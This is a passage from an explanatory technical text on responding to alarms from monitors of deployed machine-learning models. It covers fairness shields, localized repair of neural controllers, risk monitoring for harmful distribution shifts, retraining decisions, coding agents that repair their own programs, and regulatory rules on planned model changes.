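An operator who retrains a model because its monitor raised an alarm assumes that the alarm is correct, that the model caused the violation, that new data would correct the model, and that the new model will be no worse in other respects. Any of these assumptions could be false, and the monitor's output supports only the first.

### From a violation to a new model

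An alarm can be false even when the monitor has plenty of data. In an earlier example, a bank believed that half of group B would repay, when the true share was 40%, so its monitor reported an equal opportunity gap of 0.16 where none existed. Retraining to close that measured gap would have created a real gap of 0.20, because the bank would have had to lend to everyone in group B who would repay, compared with 80% of such people in group A.

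A true alarm may have a cause outside the model. The delivery robot that braked too late on ice had correctly recognised the woman in front of it, so training its network on more pictures would not have shortened the braking distance.

Even when the model is at fault, retraining it on the available data may make it worse. In the earlier example of late outcomes, eight of the 100 three-year loans had defaulted after one year and nobody had finished repaying. A bank that retrained on the loans with known outcomes would be training on defaults alone, and the new model would refuse everyone.

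A new model can be better on average but worse for some people. An update can break behaviour users relied on even as overall accuracy improves (*Where Did the Update Go?*, 2026).

In an invented example, a model makes errors on 10% of 900 applicants from towns and 10% of 100 applicants from the countryside. Its replacement makes errors on 8% of the town applicants and 20% of the rural ones. The overall error rate falls from 10% to 9.2%, but rural applicants get twice as many wrong decisions.

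Retraining is the slowest available response. An operator can instead override individual decisions or repair only the part of the system that fails.

### Fairness shields

A shield leaves the model as it is and changes some of its decisions. The shields in *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) keep the observed gap between two groups within a tolerance at the end of a fixed number of decisions. For each applicant, the shield receives the applicant's group, the model's recommendation and a penalty for changing it, and then makes the final decision. The penalty can be the same for everyone, or lower for borderline cases. The method picks the shield with the lowest expected total penalty among all those that meet the tolerance in every possible run.

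Suppose the bank's gap in approval rates must be at most 0.15 after 20 applicants. After 18, it has approved 5 of 9 people from group A and 4 of 9 from group B. Applicant 19 belongs to group A, and the model recommends a loan. Each change to a recommendation carries a penalty of 1. Applicants are equally likely to come from either group, and the model recommends loans for 60% of group A and 50% of group B.

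If the shield grants this loan, it will have to refuse applicant 20 if that person is from group A and approve them if they are from group B, because any other ending leaves a gap of at least 0.19. If it refuses the loan, every possible ending is within the tolerance. The expected costs are

grant the loan: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55

refuse the loan: 1 + 0 = 1

The shield therefore follows the model and risks having to intervene at the next step. If the penalty for changing the recommendation for applicant 19 were only 0.4, the shield would refuse the loan. To prepare for every situation, a program works backwards from the last applicant. It assigns a penalty of zero to final counts within the tolerance and an infinite penalty to all others. Only the counts matter, not the order of the applicants, so the calculation for 100 applicants took about a second.

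The program requires the frequency of each combination of group, recommendation and cost. If these frequencies are wrong, the interventions cost more than necessary, but the gap still ends up within the tolerance.

In simulations with four standard data sets, models without a shield broke the demographic parity limit in 44% of cases and the equal opportunity limit in 65%, while models with a shield never broke either. The loss of accuracy from shielding varied widely. On the German credit data, with gender as the sensitive attribute, the average loss was at most 1.4% for demographic parity but more than 52% for equal opportunity. A shield for equal opportunity also needs applicants' later outcomes, which lenders don't have for the people they refuse.

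Repeating the same shield every quarter does not guarantee fairness over the year. For example, a bank might approve 20% of each group in one quarter, when 90 people from group A and 10 from group B apply, and 80% of each group in the next, when 10 from group A and 90 from group B apply. The gap in approval rates is zero in each quarter, but over both quarters the bank has approved 26% of group A and 74% of group B. Cano and colleagues therefore also built a shield that recalculates its plan from the actual history at the start of each period. It kept the gap within the tolerance in every test run, although its formal guarantee for equal opportunity applied in only about half of them.

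Shields of this kind account for a deadline from the first decision, without waiting for an alarm. In their 2025 monitoring paper, Cano and colleagues propose a shield that works more like an alarm. At each step, it calculates the probability that the run will end within the target without intervention, and it intervenes only when that probability falls below a chosen level, such as 95%. The calculation requires a known, constant approval rate.

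### Energy shields

A shield that intervenes only when necessary tends to keep the gap just inside the tolerance. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) replaces these abrupt interventions with random ones, whose probability (the "energy" in the title) grows as the running average moves away from a chosen point. This shield reverses only decisions that would push the average further away.

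The 200 invented applicants from the first section show what this means for a bank. Its model approves 60% of group A and 44% of group B, and the long-run gap should be zero. The shield must then settle at an intervention probability of

0.16 ÷ 1.16 ≈ 0.138

The shield refuses 13.8% of the group A applicants whom the model would approve, and approves 13.8% of the group B applicants whom the model would refuse. Both groups end up with an approval rate of about 0.517. If the groups are equally large, the shield changes about 8% of all decisions, and it must keep doing so as long as the model's own approval rates differ between the groups. When the bias is lasting, this constant correction is a reason to retrain the model.

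The operator sets a wide target range for the running average after an initial period and a narrower one for the long run. The shield meets the first target with a chosen probability and the second with probability 1. It needs the model's approval rates, but in the simpler setting with a single rate, it can estimate that rate as it runs and still reach the long-run target. If the rate keeps changing, for instance because the bank retrains its model, no useful shield can guarantee a particular long-run value, but a sufficiently forceful one can still keep the average within a range.

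The researchers compared energy shields with earlier shields on 500 people at a time, using 18 combinations of data, sensitive attribute and training method. All shields had a tolerance of 0.15, and the energy shields also had a long-run target of 0.075.

| Shield | Average final gap | Average number of changed decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.026 | 24.7 |
| Same plan every period | 0.036 | 23.5 |
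| Plan recalculated every period | 0.072 | 5.9 |

The last shield changed the fewest decisions because nothing required it to reduce the gap any further. Because the energy shield makes random choices, two applicants with identical records can get different decisions, which violates individual fairness.

A shield of this kind can equalise approval rates, but it cannot predict which applicants will repay. If the model's predictions have become inaccurate, the bank still needs better ones.

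### Repairing one region

When a fault is confined to certain situations, engineers can limit the change to those situations. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies controllers that meet a new obstacle after deployment. Each controller came with a barrier certificate, the type of safety proof introduced earlier. The obstacle makes some previously safe states unsafe, so the old proof no longer holds for every state it covered.

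The method draws a box around the obstacle and keeps the old controller and certificate outside it. Inside the box, it first adjusts only the last layer of the network that represents the certificate. If that fails, it adjusts the controller as well, and if that also fails, it retrains both for the box alone. A final check confirms that the system stays safe when it crosses the edge of the box.

The table compares this with retraining the whole controller and certificate from scratch after the first new obstacle. B1 and B2 are small control problems.

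| Task | Full retraining | Local repair |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1,516 seconds | 68 seconds |
| B2 | 1,310 seconds | 50 seconds |
| Car climbing a hill | 1,114 seconds | 322 seconds |
| Pendulum | no result in two hours | 932 seconds |

Full retraining failed on every later obstacle, while local repair took 11 to 86 seconds for each of the next two. Where retraining succeeded, Lv and colleagues report that their method was 17.3 times as fast on average, but there were only three such cases, ranging from 3.5 to 26 times as fast. After five obstacles, the repaired controllers earned 16.2% less reward than the original ones.

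The team also compared repair with a shield that corrected the controller whenever it approached an obstacle. Over 200 runs of B1 with three obstacles, the shield intervened 1,354 times and used 573 seconds of computing time, compared with 96 seconds for the repairs. The shield would be the better choice for an obstacle that soon disappears, because a repair is wasted once the obstacle is gone.

Local repair requires knowing where the fault is. The method takes the obstacle's position and a model of how the system moves as inputs. A gap in approval rates can rarely be traced to one place, since it may result from small differences across thousands of decisions.

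### When only retraining will do

Retraining addresses the cause when the relation between inputs and correct answers has changed in many situations at once, as it did for many models during the COVID-19 pandemic. It is also necessary when a network receives inputs from a class it never learned, so active monitoring retrains the network once people have labelled enough examples. In both cases, the model lacks information that a shield or a small repair cannot supply. For retraining to work, the change must last long enough for the new model to be useful, and the operator needs correctly labelled data from the new conditions.

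### Alarms for harm

Many monitors raise an alarm whenever the inputs change, even if the model handles the new ones well. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, test instead whether the model's performance has become unacceptably worse. They measure performance by the risk, the expected value of a chosen loss such as the error rate. The null hypothesis is

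risk in use ≤ risk before deployment + tolerance

The operator first tests the model on labelled data from before deployment and calculates an upper bound on its original risk. During use, the monitor keeps a uniformly sound lower bound on the risk and raises an alarm when this exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance. The error probabilities of the two bounds add up to δ, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ.

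In simulations, 1,000 test examples gave an upper bound about 0.025 above the measured risk. With a measured error rate of 10% and a tolerance of 5 percentage points, a model would therefore set off an alarm only once the lower bound on its error rate in deployment passed 17.5%. If its error rate rose to 16% and stayed there, the model would exceed the tolerance, but the monitor would probably never report it. More test data before deployment would narrow the range of excessive error rates that the monitor misses.

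Podkopaev and Ramdas tried the method on a network trained on clean images of handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. They tested it with digits that they had blurred, shifted or covered with zigzag lines. Only the shifts consistently did enough harm to set off the alarm, although to a person they look like the mildest change. In a second test, which added artificial fog to photographs, only the thickest fog was consistently harmful. A monitor that reacted to any visible change would have triggered retraining in every case.

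When conditions keep changing, the test tracks the average risk since deployment, which reacts as slowly as the other whole-history averages described earlier. An operator can start a new test at every step and act on the first alarm from any of them, but this weakens the guarantee to an average of at least 1/δ steps before a false alarm, which is only 20 steps for δ = 0.05. Guaranteeing an average of at least 10,000 steps requires δ = 0.0001.

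Later work extends the method. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses betting, as in the e-processes described earlier, to track a risk that changes repeatedly and unpredictably. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) covers models that keep adjusting to incoming data and aims to show when such a model should be taken offline for retraining.

All of these tests are easiest with many true labels, which are often expensive. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the number needed by letting a second model label the rest of the data. A small sample with true labels then corrects the second model's mistakes. Suppose the second model's labels imply an error rate of 12% on 10,000 unlabelled inputs. On 200 inputs with true labels, the actual error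 rate is 15%, but the second model's labels imply 11%. The estimate is

12% + (15% − 11%) = 16%

The correction makes the estimate right on average and preserves the limit on false alarms, however bad the second model is. A poor second model only delays the alarm. But the inputs with true labels must be a random sample, and a bank's repaid and defaulted loans are not a random sample of its applicants.

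### Costs of acting and waiting

A harmful change can still be too small or too brief to justify a new model. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) gives a simple rule:

retrain if P(shift) > cost of retraining ÷ cost of keeping an outdated model

If retraining costs €20,000 and an outdated model would lose the bank €100,000, the bank should retrain once it thinks a lasting change is more than 20% likely. This rule assumes that retraining would prevent nearly the whole loss. If it would prevent only half, the threshold doubles to 40%. A 5% significance level does not give the probability of a lasting change, which also depends on how common such changes are.

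*When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) likewise treats the decision as a trade-off between the cost of retraining and the cost of errors. Its method forecasts future performance, because the savings from a new model must cover the cost of retraining before that model also becomes outdated.

### Agents that repair their own programs

Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, measured how much the choice of trigger matters. They studied language-model agents that write a program for a task, improve it over several rounds, and then let it run alone. Repair here means that the agent rewrites the program, with no retraining of the language model. The tasks included playing the arcade game Seaquest, managing a simulated online service, and compiling daily reports from simulated apps.

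The researchers changed each environment in ways that left the task possible, such as making the divers in Seaquest swim away from the submarine that should rescue them. A program counted as failing if it kept less than half of its original performance. The agents had also written checks to run alongside their programs, but these missed 52% of failures in Seaquest, 64% in the online service and 89% in the reports. One check tested whether reaching a diver added one to the number on board. Once the divers swam away, the submarine never reached one, so the check never ran.

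Agents built on OpenAI's Codex could usually fix the failures their checks had missed. They repaired 69 of 77 in Seaquest and all 92 in the other two tasks, without being told what had changed.

To measure the loss from missed alarms, the researchers replayed ten-day deployments in which the environment changed before day 4. Each trigger could call the agent once, after the first day with an alarm, and every trigger used the same recorded repair sessions. The table shows the total value of the work in failing deployments, where 1 is the value without any change.

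| What calls the agent | Seaquest | Online service |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| The program's own checks | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| A monitor the agent wrote on request | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| A general monitor based on records of normal runs | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| An alarm when a day's success halves | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| A call on the day of the change | 0.86 | 0.83 |

Even a perfect repairer, if triggered only by the program's own checks, would have raised the value by just 0.01 in Seaquest and 0.03 in the online service. Better triggers helped much less when repairs usually failed. With two weaker models, the general monitor raised the value from 0.38 to only 0.46 for one and 0.47 for the other.

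The general monitor rarely raised alarms on unchanged episodes (at most 3% in these two tasks). But it also reacted to harmless changes, raising alarms in 69% of the Seaquest cases and 52% of the online-service cases in which the program still worked. The simple rule about success raised alarms in 11% of those Seaquest cases and none of those online-service cases. That rule needs an outcome the program can observe, and a program compiling a report could not check whether the report was correct.

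Unnecessary alarms matter more when repairs take more resources. Across all 48 changed deployments of the online service, including those where the change was harmless, the general monitor opened a repair session in 83% and the program's own checks did so in 42%. With no deduction for repair sessions, the values were 0.89 for the general monitor and 0.74 for the program's own checks. Deducting a full day's work for each session would lower them to 0.81 and 0.70. The general monitor stays ahead until the deduction reaches about 3.7 days' work per session. All these deployments included a change, so the break-even deduction would be lower for a service whose environment rarely changes.

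Clearer instructions also helped. When the researchers told Codex that only a failed check would call it back, the share of failures that new programs missed fell from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to zero in the reports. Three open models given the same explanation still missed 84% to 100% of failures in the reports.

### A new model needs a new monitor

The monitor's guarantee no longer holds after retraining, so the monitor has to start counting again. Suppose the old model had a gap of 0.16 over 10,000 applicants from each group, and the new one has no gap. If the monitor kept its old counts, it would still report a gap of 0.145 after another 1,000 applicants from each group. Keeping the counts could also delay detection of a new bias if the old model had a long record of fair decisions.

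Each time the monitor is restarted for a new model, there is another chance of error. If each of ten successive models gets its own monitor with δ = 0.05, and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is up to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. To keep the total to at most 5%, the operator can divide that 5% among the models. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, gives the kth update a share proportional to 1/k², the rule described earlier for dividing δ among points in time.

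The next table shows the effect on the uniformly sound monitor from the section on signalling unfairness. With the full 5%, that monitor needs about 4,010 applicants per group to detect an observed gap of 0.10.

| Model | Error allowance | Applicants needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.030 | 4,230 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 4,860 |
| 10 | 0.0003 | 6,300 |

The allowance shrinks a hundredfold between the first model and the tenth, but the number of applicants grows by only about half, because that number depends on the logarithm of the allowance. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) proves a similar result for regularly updated AI systems that analyse data, where the number of simulated studies needed to validate an update grows with the logarithm of the update's position in the sequence.

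Frequent retraining is a bigger problem than the shrinking allowance. A bank that replaces its model after every 3,000 applicants per group will never detect a gap of 0.10 with this monitor, however it divides the 5%.

### Checks before redeployment

A bank can avoid some of this waiting by testing the new model before using it. Seldonian algorithms build such a test into training. The algorithm splits the data in two, as Hoag, Kostas and colleagues explain in *Seldonian Toolkit*. It trains a candidate model on one part and uses the other, the safety data, to check whether the candidate meets the specification with the required confidence. If the candidate fails this check, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

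Suppose the gap in approval rates must be at most 0.15 with 95% confidence, and the safety data contain 500 people from each group. With the Hoeffding intervals used earlier, the two margins add up to 0.13. A candidate with an observed gap of 0.01 passes, but one with a gap of 0.05 fails because its true gap could be as large as 0.18, even though it may well be fair enough. In an example with invented house prices, Hoag and colleagues' program needed about 1,000 data points before it returned any model. Its models were less accurate than ordinary ones but never broke the fairness requirement, which the ordinary ones always did.

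The guarantee covers people like those in the safety data, and it assumes that the data are used for only one test. If an engineer keeps training candidates and testing them on the same data, one will eventually pass by luck. If no candidate passes, the bank must override the decisions of the model that set off the alarm, or stop using that model, until more data arrive.

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) presents a method for finding updates that preserve a property whatever the new data contain. The method can work only if the current model already has the property. After a true alarm, it cannot make the model meet the specification it violated, but it could keep retraining from breaking others that the model still meets.

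Balachandran checks that a new model is no worse overall by comparing its decisions with those of the old one. Where both models give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so only disagreements can change the error rate. If the models disagree on 3% of inputs, their error rates differ by at most 3 percentage points, and an operator who tolerates a difference of 5 points needs no labels. If the disagreement rate exceeds the operator's tolerance, people label a sample of the disagreements. In tests with 785 pairs of models, 56% of the harmless updates passed without labels. When labels were needed, the median number was 327, compared with 2,906 for labelling inputs at random.

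A low overall disagreement rate can hide a large change for a small group. If 10% of applicants live in the countryside and the 3% disagreement falls entirely on them, 30% of the decisions about them would change. Balachandran's method can give separate verdicts for such groups if the operator names them.

A model retrained after an alarm is meant to decide some cases differently from the old one, so *Where Did the Update Go?* has the operator declare, before training, where decisions may change. After training, a test on live inputs measures how often decisions changed elsewhere. For example, a bank might declare that the update concerns applicants with short credit histories, and reject the new model if it changes more than 1% of decisions about other applicants.

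If each new model may be one percentage point less accurate than the last, ten approved updates can lower accuracy by ten points. Researchers in medicine call this gradual decline "bio-creep". In simulations, *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) found that it occurred regularly under approval rules without error guarantees. Rules that limited errors across the whole sequence of updates controlled it and still let most improvements through. However, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that such limits hold only if the data distribution stays the same, which is not the case for a bank that retrains because of drift. Comparing every new model with the original as well as with its predecessor would at least make a gradual decline visible.

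### Rules on planned changes

Regulators in the United States and the European Union let companies agree on some changes with them in advance. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. In its guidance for devices that use AI, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. The manufacturer can then make changes covered by the plan without a new application.

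The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn in use do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. The Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment had postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

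Under either system, a company that wants an alarm to lead directly to a new model must define the permitted changes and the tests in advance. An unforeseen repair may need new approval, and while the company waits, it can only restrict or withdraw the old model.
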